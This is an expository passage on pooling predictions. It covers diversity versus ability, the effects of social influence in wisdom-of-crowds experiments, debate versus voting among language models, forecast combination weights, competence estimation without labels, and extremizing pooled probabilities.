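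Hong and Page also simulated groups of ten searchers looking for high values on a ring of 2,000 positions, each with a random value of up to 100. The searchers differed in the three step lengths they used to look ahead. The ten best searchers reached about 92.6 on average, and ten random ones reached about 94.5.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson criticized the result in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014). She pointed out that the theorem as stated fails if two solutions can have the same value. She argued that the corrected theorem is close to trivial, because the random group contains everybody and the group of experts contains many copies of one expert. She attributed the simulation results to the group's random selection, not its diversity, and objected to using the theorem to support social policy.

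Three replies followed. Daniel Kuehn (2017) defended the result against her challenge to its mathematics. Daniel Singer (2019), in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability*, answered her point about the simulations. He argued that random selection helps there because it tends to produce groups whose members search differently, so diversity still explains the success. In the original simulations, the value of one position gives no information about the values of its neighbours. Patrick Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, made the landscape less random, so that good solutions lie near other good ones. They found that the advantage of diversity depended on how random the landscape was and that groups of the best searchers could do better, and they warned against reading the original result too broadly.

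Thompson is right that the theorem gives no general reason to prefer diverse groups to able ones, since it compares a complete set of types with copies of a single type. Singer's reply shows that the simulations do illustrate a real mechanism, the one by which Cal helps Ann. In a team that searches, a member is still worth adding if it can make progress where all the others are stuck, however weak it is otherwise.

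That fact carries over only partly to prediction. Hong and Page's searchers can recognise a better solution, so, as with the oracle, one person who can improve the answer is enough. Members of a vote or an average lack this ability, and a weak member's wrong answers count as much as its right ones.

### A rule for the next member

For averages of quantities, the condition for adding a member also ranks the candidates. The current pool contributes the same amount to the new error whoever joins, so the best candidate has the lowest value of

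its average squared error + 2 × the sum of its average error products with each member

Suppose each member has an error variance of 1, and the errors of any two members have a correlation of 0.3. One candidate has the same error variance and the same correlation with the members. Another is 1.5 times as noisy, but its errors have a correlation of only 0.1 with theirs.

| Members already in the pool | 1 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
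|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the accurate, similar candidate | 1.60 | 3.40 | 4.00 | 7.00 |
| Score of the noisier, different candidate | 2.55 | 3.45 | 3.75 | 5.25 |

The similar candidate is the better choice up to the fifth member, and the different one is better from the sixth on. Difference matters more as the pool grows because a candidate's overlap counts once for each existing member, while its own noise counts only once. A builder should therefore choose for accuracy first, then for difference, and stop when no candidate would improve the pool.

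Estimating how much members' errors overlap takes many past cases. With only a few, it is safer to rank candidates by accuracy and, among those that are nearly equal, to prefer one with a different source of evidence, method or developer. When members vote, the builder can count the majority's errors with and without the candidate on cases not used to choose it. For large classifiers that are already mostly right and confident, the evidence favours working on a better network over making the present ones disagree. If members can recognise a better answer, as with a proof or a working program, the builder should look for a candidate that solves the cases on which all the present members fail.

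## Deciding whether predictors may see each other's answers

Once the builder has chosen the members, letting them see each other's answers before they give their own need not harm the pool, though the usual advice is to keep them apart. People who see each other's estimates tend to move closer together, which reduces the pool's ambiguity. But the squared error of the mean equals the average squared error minus ambiguity, so the pool does no worse if the average squared error falls by at least as much as ambiguity does.

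Pilgrim and Becker (2024), in *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy*, apply this decomposition to changes in error. If members' estimates converge and their mean does not change, the pool's error stays the same, and the average member's squared error falls by exactly the ambiguity lost.

In the earlier example, three people estimated 90, 100 and 125 when the true value was 100. Suppose they hear that their mean is 105 and each moves halfway towards it. In two variations, one person keeps their original estimate.

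| | New estimates | Squared error of the mean | Ambiguity | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the exchange | 90, 100, 125 | 25 | 216.7 | 241.7 |
| Everyone moves | 97.5, 102.5, 115 | 25 | 54.2 | 79.2 |
| The middle person stays put | 97.5, 100, 115 | 17.4 | 59.7 | 77.1 |
| The highest person stays put | 97.5, 102.5, 125 | 69.4 | 143.1 | 212.5 |

The pooled estimate improves if the person who doesn't revise is accurate and worsens if that person is far off. Even in the last row, the members' average error falls, because ambiguity falls by more than the pool's error rises. Pilgrim and Becker reanalysed 2,236 trials from six published papers and found that estimates moved closer together in 90 percent of them and further apart in 9 percent. The identity holds for any data, so the trials are useful as evidence of how often people converge.

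Exchanging estimates can't reveal an error that everyone shares. If the true value had been 150, the pool would still have been 45 too low after everyone moved halfway to the mean, and the three people would have agreed more closely on a wrong answer. Eger (2018), in *(Failure of the) Wisdom of the crowds*, studied a model in which people repeatedly average one another's views and learn to trust those who came close to the truth on earlier topics. Even with that feedback, a group with some biased members generally settles on a blend of the biased and unbiased starting beliefs.

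### Seeing only the numbers

*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) reports the best-known experimental evidence against letting predictors see each other's answers. The researchers divided 144 students in Zurich into twelve groups of twelve and asked each group six questions about Swiss geography and crime, such as how many murders the police had registered in 2006. Each student sat alone at a computer and answered every question five times. For two questions the students saw the group's mean after each round, for two they saw everyone's estimates, and for two they saw nothing about the others' answers. They earned money for answers within 40 percent of the truth, but not for agreeing with each other.

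Many students were wrong by a factor of ten or more, and a few huge guesses dominated the mean. For Switzerland's population density, which Lorenz and colleagues put at 184 inhabitants per square kilometre, the mean of the first estimates was 2,644 and the geometric mean was 132. They therefore measured all errors on a logarithmic scale, which makes the geometric mean the crowd's answer.

When students saw each other's estimates, the spread of those estimates fell sharply, but the crowd's error changed only slightly. The students also became more confident, and the true value lay closer to the edge of their range. Compared with groups that saw no other estimates, a range around the middle estimate had to extend about one estimate further on each side to include the true value.

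Lorenz and colleagues concluded that social influence undermines the wisdom of crowds. But if the spread of estimates falls and the crowd's error does not rise, the average student must have become more accurate. Becker (2018), in *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, notes that Farrell later reanalyzed the same data and found this improvement. Becker also argues that the experiment had too little statistical power to detect a modest gain for the crowd.

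The remaining harm is to outsiders, such as a minister who consults twelve experts after they have seen each other's answers and may mistake their narrow range of forecasts for certainty. For example, estimates of 90, 100 and 125 have a range that includes a true value of 94. If everyone moves halfway to the mean, the range shrinks to 97.5 to 115 and no longer includes it.

### Who moves and who stays put

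Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola published a larger version of the test in 2017. They recruited 1,360 people online and put 1,040 of them into networks of 40. Participants estimated quantities from pictures, such as the calories in a meal or the percentage of a crowd wearing hats. They answered once alone and then twice more, each time after seeing the average answer of their neighbours in the network. In *decentralised* networks everyone had the same number of neighbours, while in *centralised* ones a randomly chosen person had far more neighbours than anyone else. The other 320 people answered three times without seeing anyone else's answers.

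In the decentralised networks, the spread of estimates fell by 43 percent, as in Zurich. The average individual's error fell by 23 percent, compared with 3 percent for people who saw nothing. The error of the crowd's mean fell by 10 percent.

The participants' mean improved because accurate people revised their answers less. The correlation between a person's first error and the size of their revision was 0.41. Part of this correlation arose because accurate people already agreed with their neighbours, but it was still 0.25 after Becker and his co-authors allowed for that agreement. Groups with a stronger correlation also improved more.

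A model that the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974 explains why stubbornness matters. In each round, everyone replaces their estimate with a weighted average of their own and their neighbours'. If everyone sees everyone else and this continues until they agree, each person's influence on the final answer is proportional to

1 / (1 − weight on own estimate)

Suppose the person who said 100 keeps 80 percent weight on their own estimate and the other two keep 50 percent. That person then has an influence of 5 and the others have 2 each, so the group settles on 103.3, closer to the truth than the original mean of 105. If the person who said 125 keeps 80 percent instead, the group settles on 111.7.

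Pilgrim and Becker give the general rule for how far the mean moves:

shift of the mean = spread of the estimates × inequality of influence × correlation between influence and estimate

The spread is the standard deviation of the first estimates, and the inequality is the standard deviation of the influences divided by their mean. In the version where the group settles on 103.3, the shift is 14.7 × 0.47 × (−0.24) = −1.7. If people have equal influence, or if their influence is unrelated to their first estimates, the mean doesn't move. Giving accurate people more influence helps only up to a point, because a group that follows only its most accurate member loses the benefit of averaging.

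In the centralised networks, one person had enough influence to decide the result. Averaged over all trials, the crowd's error did not reliably change. The next table separates the tasks by whether the central person's first estimate pulled the crowd towards or away from the truth.

| | Error of the mean | Error of the median |
|---|---|---|
| Decentralised network | −10% | −12% |
| Centralised, centre pulls towards the truth | −43% | −48% |
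| Centralised, centre pulls away from the truth | +19% | +32% |

Nobody can use the middle row as advice, because sorting the tasks this way requires knowing the right answers. A central person can also help without being accurate. If the truth is 100 and the crowd's mean is 90, a central person who says 120 pulls the crowd in the right direction.

### Skewed estimates and the choice of accuracy measure

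Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, found that even central figures can help on some questions. They reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people, including those in Zurich and in Becker's networks. Unequal influence tended to help the group when most estimates were low and a few were enormous. It tended to hurt when the estimates were spread evenly around their centre. They treat open discussion as unequal influence too, since some people talk more or persuade better.

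Whether unequal influence improves a group's estimate can depend on how accuracy is measured. Suppose nine people guess 100, which is correct, and one guesses 1,000, so the mean is 190. If one person picked at random gets a third of the weight and the mean gets the other two thirds, the estimate is 160 nine times in ten and 460 one time in ten. Almaatouq and colleagues count how often unequal influence comes closer to the truth than the plain mean, which here is 90 percent of the time. But its expected squared error is 16,200, twice the plain mean's 8,100. Someone worried about rare large errors would do better to take the median, which is 100.

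Members who work together repeatedly may also learn whom to follow. In the simulations in *Dynamical networks of influence in small group discussions*, averaging separate answers beat discussion when members had similar skills, but discussion did better in the long run when skills varied, because members learned who performed best.

### Groups that talk

*Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) studied people who could talk to each other, whereas people in Zurich and in Becker's networks saw only numbers. At a public event in Buenos Aires, 5,180 people wrote down answers to eight general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. They then formed groups of five and had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of the eight. Finally, everyone answered all eight again alone.

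Among the 280 groups with complete data, the average of four group answers had an error 49 percent smaller than the average of all 1,400 people's first answers. But a single group's answer was no better than the average of five separate people. Discussion moved the groups' answers closer to the truth on average, but it also made them differ more from each other.

Those two effects are enough to produce the pattern. Suppose each person's estimate has the same bias of 6 and a standard deviation of 20, while a group's agreed answer has a bias of 3 and a standard deviation of 10, slightly more than the 8.9 for a plain average of five people's estimates. The table gives the expected squared errors.

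| People | Separate answers, averaged | Answers of groups of five, averaged |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 116 | 109 |
| 20 | 56 | 34 |
| 1,400 | 36.3 | 9.4 |

Adding more people who predict separately can't bring the squared error below 36, the square of their shared bias. Four groups get below 36 because discussion halved the bias and the groups' remaining errors were independent.

Navajas and colleagues' second round of private answers confirms that separation between groups matters. Averaging the answers of people from different groups gave an error 26 percent lower, on average, than averaging whole groups. Revising answers to questions that nobody had discussed reduced the crowd's error by less than 3 percent, so a second chance to think doesn't explain the gain.

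Navajas and colleagues compared the groups' answers with seven mechanical rules, including the median and an average weighted by confidence, and the groups beat all of them. This suggests that the groups did more than throw out silly guesses, which any robust average would do. In a second experiment with 100 students, participants rated "We shared arguments and reasoned together" highest among six descriptions of how they had agreed.

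People's own accounts of what they did are weak evidence, but chat transcripts support the same conclusion. Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues (2025), in *Collective problem decomposition drives the wisdom of deliberative crowds*, had 125 groups of four discuss such questions in text chatrooms. Some groups mostly combined their first estimates. Others broke the question into parts, for example by treating the Eiffel Tower as 100 storeys of 3.5 metres each, which gives 350 metres. Trained readers rated the chats, and groups that broke the question up tended to have smaller errors, though the correlation was only −0.20.

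In a randomised test on 60 more groups, those told to break the question into parts did better than those told to share and combine their numbers, which supports a causal link. The effect was small, about a quarter of a standard deviation, and only just statistically significant. In a third study, people who broke questions into parts in groups improved more than people who did so alone.

The three well-known experiments therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. In Zurich, people could only copy each other's numbers, and the crowd's error stayed about the same while individuals improved. Becker's networks were larger, and the accurate people stuck to their estimates, which made the crowd slightly more accurate. The groups in Buenos Aires could exchange reasons, which can correct an error that everyone started with. All three experiments used numerical questions, mostly about facts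 that someone in the group could estimate by reasoning. Economists forecasting next year's growth may have no such arguments to exchange.

### Influence without contact

Keeping members apart does not make them independent if they use the same information. Broomell and Budescu, who collected the high correlations between experts mentioned earlier, trace them largely to the cues that experts share. Suppose three cues about a house's price each have an independent error with a variance of 1, and each valuer averages two of them. If two valuers both use the first and second cues, they make identical errors, and their average has an error variance of 0.5. If one uses the first and second and the other uses the second and third, their errors have a correlation of 0.5 and their average has an error variance of 0.375. With four cues and no overlap, that variance would be 0.25.

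*Metawisdom of the Crowd* (Atwell and Twyman, 2023) studies *decision aids*, such as charts, summaries or rules of thumb prepared to help others decide. In its example of graduate admissions, test scores help each evaluator, but a committee whose members all rely on the scores loses whatever the letters and transcripts would have added.

An aid can make each person's prediction more accurate and still make the combined prediction less accurate. Suppose twenty people each have an error variance of 4, and the errors of any two people have a correlation of 0.1. An aid halves each person's error variance, but the errors of people who use the same aid have a correlation of 0.9. Errors from different aids are uncorrelated.

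| | One member's error variance | Error variance of the average of twenty |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | 4 | 0.58 |
| Everyone uses one aid | 2 | 1.81 |
| Two aids, ten people each | 2 | 0.91 |
| Four aids, five people each | 2 | 0.46 |

A single aid makes each member twice as good but the pool about three times worse. With four aids, the pool is better than with none.

Atwell and Twyman tested whether people who choose their own aids divide themselves among them in a way that helps the crowd. In one experiment, 947 people predicted the latest US inflation figure before its release. In another, 1,198 people estimated the number of candies in a bowl. In both, crowds whose members chose their own aids were more accurate than crowds whose members were randomly assigned aids from the same set. The gain came from the variety of errors that different aids produced, not from more people choosing the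 best aid. A manager who gives a whole team the most accurate dashboard may therefore make the team's average less accurate.

### Votes and language models

Exchanging answers affects votes differently from estimates. Suppose five members are each wrong on 20 percent of yes-or-no questions, independently, and each adopts the majority's answer after seeing all five. The average member's error falls from 20 to 5.8 percent, but the majority is still wrong on 5.8 percent of questions because its answers have not changed. The share of questions that all five get wrong rises from 0.03 to 5.8 percent, so a judge who could have picked out a correct minority answer no longer can.

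Becker warns that the mechanism that helped his networks may also fail for yes-or-no questions. Confident people appear to be more accurate only when the majority is right, so letting people exchange answers may strengthen a wrong majority. Errors spread similarly in the jury model, from the opinion leader to the followers.

Developers of language models face the same choice. They can let several models read each other's answers and revise them, which they often call *debate*, or collect separate answers and count votes. A fair comparison gives both methods the same number of model calls, since each revision uses a call that could have produced another separate answer.

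In the earlier example, every answer is wrong on the same 5 percent of questions, and each is wrong independently about 16 percent of the time on the rest. Three models that answer and then revise twice use nine calls. If revising only makes them follow the majority, they are wrong on 11.4 percent of questions, as often as the majority of their first answers. The majority of nine separate answers is wrong on 5.7 percent. To match that, the three models would have to correct half of their wrong majority answers through discussion, without changing any right ones to wrong.

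But even nine hundred separate answers would fail on the 5 percent of questions that everyone gets wrong. Discussion can do better than any vote only by solving some of those questions, for instance if one model spots a false step that all of them took. Real models share many errors before they interact, and repeated answers from one model share even more, so extra votes help less in practice than in this example.

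On the hardest questions, Pappu and colleagues' teams of four models did slightly worse after discussion than their best single model did alone, even though a four-model discussion needs at least four times as many calls as one model's answer. This is evidence against using discussion to beat the best member. It doesn't show whether four separate votes would have done better than the discussion, which a builder needs to know before choosing either.

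A builder can also make fewer calls by consulting a third predictor only when the first two disagree. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested this rule in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, with a person and a program deciding separately and a second person breaking ties. When all three decide independently, the rule gives the same answer as a majority vote of the three, because two matching votes already settle it. On six data sets, from skin cancer to geopolitical forecasts, it needed 28 to 44 percent fewer human decisions than a vote of three people and was up to 10 percentage points more accurate. With three models that are each right 80 percent of the time, independently, the first two agree on 68 percent of questions, so the builder needs the third on only 32 percent.

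### A procedure for testing exchange

If predictors answer privately before seeing each other's answers, a builder can combine the answers from before and after the exchange separately and compare the two results on the same test. The builder therefore doesn't need to decide in advance whether exchange helps.

1. Have every member answer alone, with a short reason and a level of confidence. Store these answers where nobody can change them, and compute the pool's answer from them.

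2. Split the members into groups of four or five that have no contact with one another. Within each group, give everyone an equal say and ask them to exchange reasons and to break the question into parts before they mention numbers. Where possible, give the groups different sources or decision aids.

3. Have every member answer again, alone. Include some questions that nobody discusses. In the experiments above, people who simply answered again improved a little, and the undiscussed questions measure that effect.

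4. When the truth is known, compute the same figures for both rounds. For estimates, these are the squared error of the mean, the average squared error and the ambiguity. For votes, they are the majority's error rate and the all-wrong rate. Language models need another comparison, with a vote of as many separate answers as the discussion used calls.

5. Use the second round for future questions only if its pool has the lower error on many past ones. If the average member improved and the pool didn't, the exchange taught the members something but gave the person who relies on the pool no better answer.

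6. Judge uncertainty from the spread of the first round, even if the answer comes from the second. A narrow second round may only mean that members copied each other.

Comparing the two rounds also shows who resisted changing their answers. Madirolas and de Polavieja (2015), in *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*, developed a method for identifying these people, on the view that they tend to know more. Becker's results support that view for numerical questions. However, Navajas and colleagues found that weighting each person by resistance gave less accurate answers than the ones the groups agreed on, so a builder should check on past questions that the people who resisted were the accurate ones.

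## Choosing the combination rule and the pool's confidence

Whoever pools the members' answers has to choose how to combine them and decide how far to trust the result. The plain mean and the majority vote count every member equally. A rule that gives better members more weight should do better, and for averages of quantities there is an exact formula for the best weights, but getting better results with it in practice is harder than it looks.

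### The best weights for an average

Bates and Granger's 1969 paper, *The Combination of Forecasts*, combined two sets of forecasts of airline traffic and used each set's past errors to decide how much weight it deserved. Suppose two unbiased forecasts have errors with standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation r. The combined error has the smallest variance when the first forecast's weight is

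w = (s₂² − r × s₁s₂) / (s₁² + s₂² − 2r × s₁s₂)

and the second forecast's weight is 1 − w. The denominator is the variance of the difference between the two forecasts.

If the standard deviations are 1 and 1.5 and the correlation is 0.8, the better forecast gets a weight of (2.25 − 1.2)/(1 + 2.25 − 2.4) = 1.05/0.85 ≈ 1.24, and the worse one gets −0.24. The negative weight is useful because the worse forecast tends to exaggerate the better one's errors. When the worse forecast is 10 units above the better one, the better one is about 2.4 units too high on average, so forecasts of 100 and 110 combine to 97.6.

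The weight turns negative because the correlation exceeds 0.67, the limit given earlier for a candidate 1.5 times as noisy. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues express this limit in *The forecast combination puzzle* as the ratio of the smaller standard deviation to the larger.

The best weights reduce the error variance only from 1, for the better forecast alone, to 0.95, while equal weights raise it to 1.41. Most of the benefit in this example therefore comes from not averaging in the bad forecast, and very little comes from making use of its errors.

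With more than two forecasts, the best weights depend on every error variance and covariance. Elliott (2011), in *Averaging and the Optimal Combination of Forecasts*, shows that equal weights are best exactly when the sum of a forecast's error variance and its error covariances with all the others is the same for every forecast. This can happen even if some pairs' errors covary more than others.

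### The forecast combination puzzle

In practice, a simple average often beats a weighted one with weights estimated from past errors. James Stock and Mark Watson named this the *forecast combination puzzle* in 2004. Wang and colleagues report that it persists in the era of machine learning. In the large M4 forecasting competition, an equal-weight combination came third on the yearly series.

In Bates and Granger's own data, the formula's weights barely improved on equal weights. Liu and Vasnev (2026), in *Corrected Forecast Combinations*, reprint the errors of two methods that predicted monthly passenger miles in 1953. The methods had average squared errors of 196 and 188, and their equal-weight average had 150. Applying the formula to the same twelve months, with full hindsight, gives weights of 47 and 53 percent and an average squared error of 149.9.

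The gain is often that small, and the weights have to come from a limited record. Claeskens and colleagues work out what this costs. If the estimated weight is independent of the new forecasts, the combined error has an extra variance of

variance of the estimated weight × variance of the difference between the forecasts

For two forecasts with normally distributed errors and T past cases, this multiplies the smallest possible variance by 1 + 1/(T − 2). The table shows the result for the pair above and for a more evenly matched pair, both with a correlation of 0.8.

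| Error variance of the combination | Standard deviations 1 and 1.5 | Standard deviations 1 and 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Better forecast alone | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Equal weights | 1.413 | 0.993 |
| Weights proportional to 1/variance | 1.204 | 0.984 |
| Best weights, known exactly | 0.953 | 0.968 |
| Best weights, estimated from 20 cases | 1.006 | 1.022 |
| Best weights, estimated from 100 cases | 0.963 | 0.978 |

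In the evenly matched pair, the best weights are 73 and 27 percent, and equal weights increase the error by only 2.5 percent. With 20 cases (five years of quarterly forecasts), the estimated weight has a standard deviation of about 35 percentage points, and the resulting combination does worse than the better forecast alone. Estimated weights start to beat equal ones only after about 40 cases. In the first pair, equal weights do so badly that weights estimated from just 20 cases beat them, but using the better forecast alone works just as well.

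Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attribute the puzzle to this estimation error, based on simulations and a reanalysis of one of Stock and Watson's studies. They support the common advice to ignore the covariances and weight each forecast by the inverse of its average squared error (the third row of the table). Its weights are never negative and vary less from sample to sample, but it is still a poor rule for the badly matched pair.

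Claeskens and colleagues point out a second problem with estimating weights. People usually estimate them from the same data that produced the forecasts, so the weights and the forecasts are correlated. The combination can then be biased even if every forecast in it is unbiased. With two forecasts, the bias equals the covariance between the weight and the difference between the forecasts. "Optimal" weights are therefore not guaranteed to beat equal weights, or even a single member.

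### How much there is to gain

Elliott asked how much the best weights could improve on a simple average. He assumed that all members have the same error variance, no two errors are negatively correlated and no weight is negative. Under those conditions, the simple average has at most 11 percent more squared error than the best combination for three forecasts, and at most 25 percent more for four.

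With three forecasts, equal weights do worst relative to the best weights when two members have uncorrelated errors and the third adds nothing to them. Such pairs are rare among economists. In the Philadelphia Fed's survey, Elliott found one negative correlation among 1,229 pairs of forecasters of economic output, and most of the correlations were above 0.4. If the two useful members' errors correlate at 0.4, even the best weights reduce mean squared error by less than 5 percent compared with equal weights. Estimating the weights of m members from T past quarters increases mean squared error by roughly (m − 1)/T, which is about 10 percent for three members and 20 quarters.

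Elliott also compared simple averaging with estimated weights directly. He took all 9,015 groups of three economists with at least 15 forecasts in common since 1980, estimated the best weights on the first two thirds of each group's record, and tested them on the last third. Simple averaging beat the estimated weights in 64 percent of the groups. When he added a third method to the comparison, the estimated weights were the best of the three in 28 percent of groups and the worst in 59 percent.

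The third method is a useful compromise. It computes the plain average of every possible subset of two or more members and keeps the subset whose average did best in the past. It was the worst choice in only 12 percent of groups, because it can drop a bad member without estimating each member's exact weight.

The groups overlap heavily, so there are fewer than 9,015 independent tests. But the result agrees with older work. *Unstable Weights in the Combination of Forecasts* used simulations and four well-known forecasters' predictions of national output. It reports that the estimated weights were so unstable that a simple average was the best technique in practice.

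### When unequal weights are worth estimating

Qian, Rolling and colleagues (2015) argue in *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* that many comparisons mix up two goals, matching the best member and beating every member. If one member already uses all the available information, a combination can at best match it, but if members have different information, a combination could beat them all. Finding the best single member among K from T past cases adds an error of order log(K)/T, while finding the best weights adds about K × log(1 + T/K)/T. With ten members and 100 past cases, a builder who estimates full weights when one member is plainly best therefore adds about ten times as much error as necessary.

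They also dispute that the simple average is robust. Many published studies begin with forecasts that experts have already screened, so the pool has no very bad members to spoil the average. Adding a poor forecast, or a copy of one already in the pool, can make the average much less accurate, as it does for the badly matched pair. They also suspect publication bias, since researchers have little reason to write up cases where the simple average did poorly.

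In *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023) blame the puzzle on the usual practice of fitting each model separately and then estimating the weights. They also point out that the standard statistical tests have little power to distinguish equal weights from estimated ones. In their simulations, when the best weight on one model was 25 percent, a test detected the difference less than half the time with samples smaller than 1,000. Many reports that equal weights are "no worse" may therefore come from tests that were unlikely to detect a difference.

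Second, they prove that fitting the models and weights in one step does better than the two-step method if the sample is large enough. They tested this on two models of daily S&P 500 returns, scored by the average logarithm of the probability density each forecast gave to the actual return. Equal weights scored 3.348, weights estimated in a second step 3.346, and the one-step fit 3.360.

The paper's title overstates what the one-step method can do for most pools. Nobody can refit a panel of economists or someone else's language model, so only someone who owns all the models can use the method. Fitting the members jointly also resembles the training rule under which neural networks learned to make large errors that cancel each other. The risk of this is slight for two small models and thousands of trading days, and greater for many flexible models and a short record.

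Errors that members share make the covariances hard to estimate. *Learning from Forecast Errors* (Lee and Seregina, 2021) estimates the common part of the errors, removes it, and works out the remaining covariances from what is left. The resulting weights beat equal weights on a set of macroeconomic series.

Liu and Vasnev keep the weights unchanged and correct the average afterwards. This can reduce the error that the forecasts share, which averaging leaves in place. In the airline data, the combined forecast's errors in consecutive months had a correlation of about 0.54. Adding half of last month's error to this month's forecast cut the average squared error from 150 to 103, a larger improvement than the original averaging had brought. The same correction often improved economists' forecasts one quarter ahead, but the benefit had mostly vanished at four quarters. It works only if errors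 persist, and in simulations with little persistence it made the forecasts worse.

### Weighting votes

For votes between two answers there is also an exact rule, provided that the members err independently and someone knows how competent each one is. Suppose the answers are equally likely beforehand. A "yes" from a member who is right with probability p multiplies the odds in favour of yes by p/(1 − p), and a "no" divides them by the same number. With independent members, these factors simply multiply. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so each vote gets the weight

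log[p / (1 − p)]

and the pool chooses the side with the larger total. Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush proved in 1982 that no other rule is right more often.

Under majority voting, the expert who is right 90 percent of the time and the two colleagues who are right 60 percent of the time are together right only 79.2 percent of the time. If the team instead multiplies the odds that each voter is right, the expert has odds of 9 and each colleague has odds of 1.5. Two colleagues who agree have combined odds of 2.25, so they never overrule the expert, and the team is right 90 percent of the time. It would take six colleagues, all agreeing, to outvote the expert, because 1.5⁶ is 11.4.

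Multiplying the odds fails when members share errors. If one member is right 75 percent of the time, two are right 70 percent of the time, and all three are independent, the rule amounts to a majority vote and is right 80.5 percent of the time. If the two weaker members always give the same answer, they are one source, but the rule counts them twice and gives their answer odds of 5.4 to 1, compared with 3 to 1 for the better member's answer. They overrule the better member whenever they disagree with it, so the team is right only 70 percent of the time.

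The table lookup that Turkmen and colleagues used for language models avoids this because it does not assume independence, but it needs many labelled cases.

### Estimating competence without an answer key

Often there are no labelled cases. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published an iterative method for this situation in 1979. In their example, several doctors had judged the same patients' fitness for an anaesthetic, and no one knew the right judgments.

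1. Take the majority's answer to each case as a provisional truth.
2. Estimate how often each member errs, measured against those provisional answers. The full method has separate error rates for each possible true answer.
3. Use those error rates to weight the votes, and compute a new probability for each possible answer to each case.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the figures stop changing.

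It may seem surprising that competence can emerge from answers alone, but with three members the reason is a line of algebra. If two independent members are right with probabilities p and q, whichever answer is true, their rate of agreement satisfies

2 × agreement − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1)

Suppose A is right 80 percent of the time, B and C are each right 70 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. A then agrees with each of the others on 62 percent of cases, and B and C agree with each other on 58 percent. Doubling each agreement rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.24, 0.24 and 0.16. So (2p − 1)² for A is 0.24 × 0.24/0.16 = 0.36, which makes 2p − 1 equal to 0.6 and p equal to 80 percent. This assumes that the members are better than chance, since three members who were wrong 80, 70 and 70 percent of the time would produce the same agreement rates.

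If C instead copies B's answer half the time and otherwise answers independently, C is still right 70 percent of the time and still agrees with A on 62 percent of cases, but B and C now agree on 79 percent. The same algebra then gives badly wrong results.

| | True competence | Estimate if all are independent | Estimate if C copies B half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 80% | 66% |
| B | 70% | 70% | 88% |
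| C | 70% | 70% | 88% |

The method assumes that members agree only because they are right, so copying raises its estimate of their skill. When B and C outvote A, the resulting weights imply a 97 percent probability that they are right, but they are right only 43 percent of the time. Overall, the vote is right in 76 percent of cases, less often than A alone.

A builder who knows why members overlap, for example because two models come from one company, can treat them as a single member. Otherwise, the builder needs a set of cases with known answers, even a small one, to check the estimates. Copying can have this effect even when it isn't deliberate, and similar shared errors help explain why better vote-counting rules have done little for panels of language models.

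### Averaging probabilities makes a pool too timid

When forecasters give probabilities, the pooled probability also expresses the pool's confidence, and averaging the forecasts often makes it too cautious. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2015) explains why with two coins. A basket holds a fair coin and a two-headed one. Someone draws a coin at random, and two forecasters estimate the probability that it has two heads. Each sees one flip, and it comes up heads.

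If a coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed, seeing it land heads doubles the odds that it is two-headed, from 1 to 2. Two forecasters who each see one head will therefore both give a probability of 2/3. If they watched the same flip, the pooled probability should also be 2/3. If they watched separate flips, there have been two heads, so the odds are 4 and the pooled probability should be 4/5. The forecasts are the same in both cases, so a formula that uses only the forecasts can't give the right answer in both. Whoever combines them has to know or assume how much the forecasters' information overlaps.

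If both forecasters see heads, the average is 2/3 whether they saw the same flip or separate flips. With separate flips, the average is also underconfident when the results differ. If one forecaster sees heads and the other tails, their probabilities that the coin is two-headed are 2/3 and 0, which average 1/3. But the tail proves that the coin is fair, so the right answer is 0.

Each forecaster here is *calibrated*, which means that the events to which that forecaster gives a probability of 2/3 happen two thirds of the time. Satopää and colleagues cite a 2010 proof by Ranjan and Gneiting that averages of calibrated forecasts are generally underconfident. The usual repair is *extremizing*, which pushes the average further from one half. A common way to do it is to raise the odds to a power a:

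new odds = (average odds)ᵃ

Raising the pooled odds to a power of 1 leaves them unchanged. If two forecasters each say 2/3 after seeing separate flips, the right power is 2, which raises the odds from 2:1 to 4:1.

### How far to push

The right power for the geometric mean of the odds depends on how much of their information the members share. Suppose both outcomes are equally likely beforehand, and each member sees one signal that is normally distributed around the truth. If the errors of any two signals have a correlation of r, the right power is the pool's effective number of predictors at that correlation. For ten forecasters who all say 70 percent, this rule gives the following results.

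| Correlation between the signals' errors | Right power | Right pooled probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 99.98% |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 98.9% |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 90.8% |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 73.8% |
| 1 | 1 | 70% |

Satopää and colleagues use a more general model, in which each forecaster sees some of a common stock of small pieces of evidence for and against the event. They find that the right amount of extremizing grows with the number of forecasters, their combined knowledge and the variety of their information. It shrinks when forecasters collaborate or share sources. Unless they all use the same information, a little extremizing is more likely to help than to hurt in this model, but it can still hurt on any particular question.

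Making the pooled forecast too extreme can greatly increase its expected log loss. Suppose ten forecasters have all read the same article, each reports a 70 percent chance, and the event really has that chance. Reporting 70 percent has an expected log loss of 0.61. Treating the forecasters as independent and reporting 99.98 percent has an expected log loss of about 2.5, because the event fails to happen three times in ten and the pooled forecast gives that outcome a probability of only 0.02 percent.

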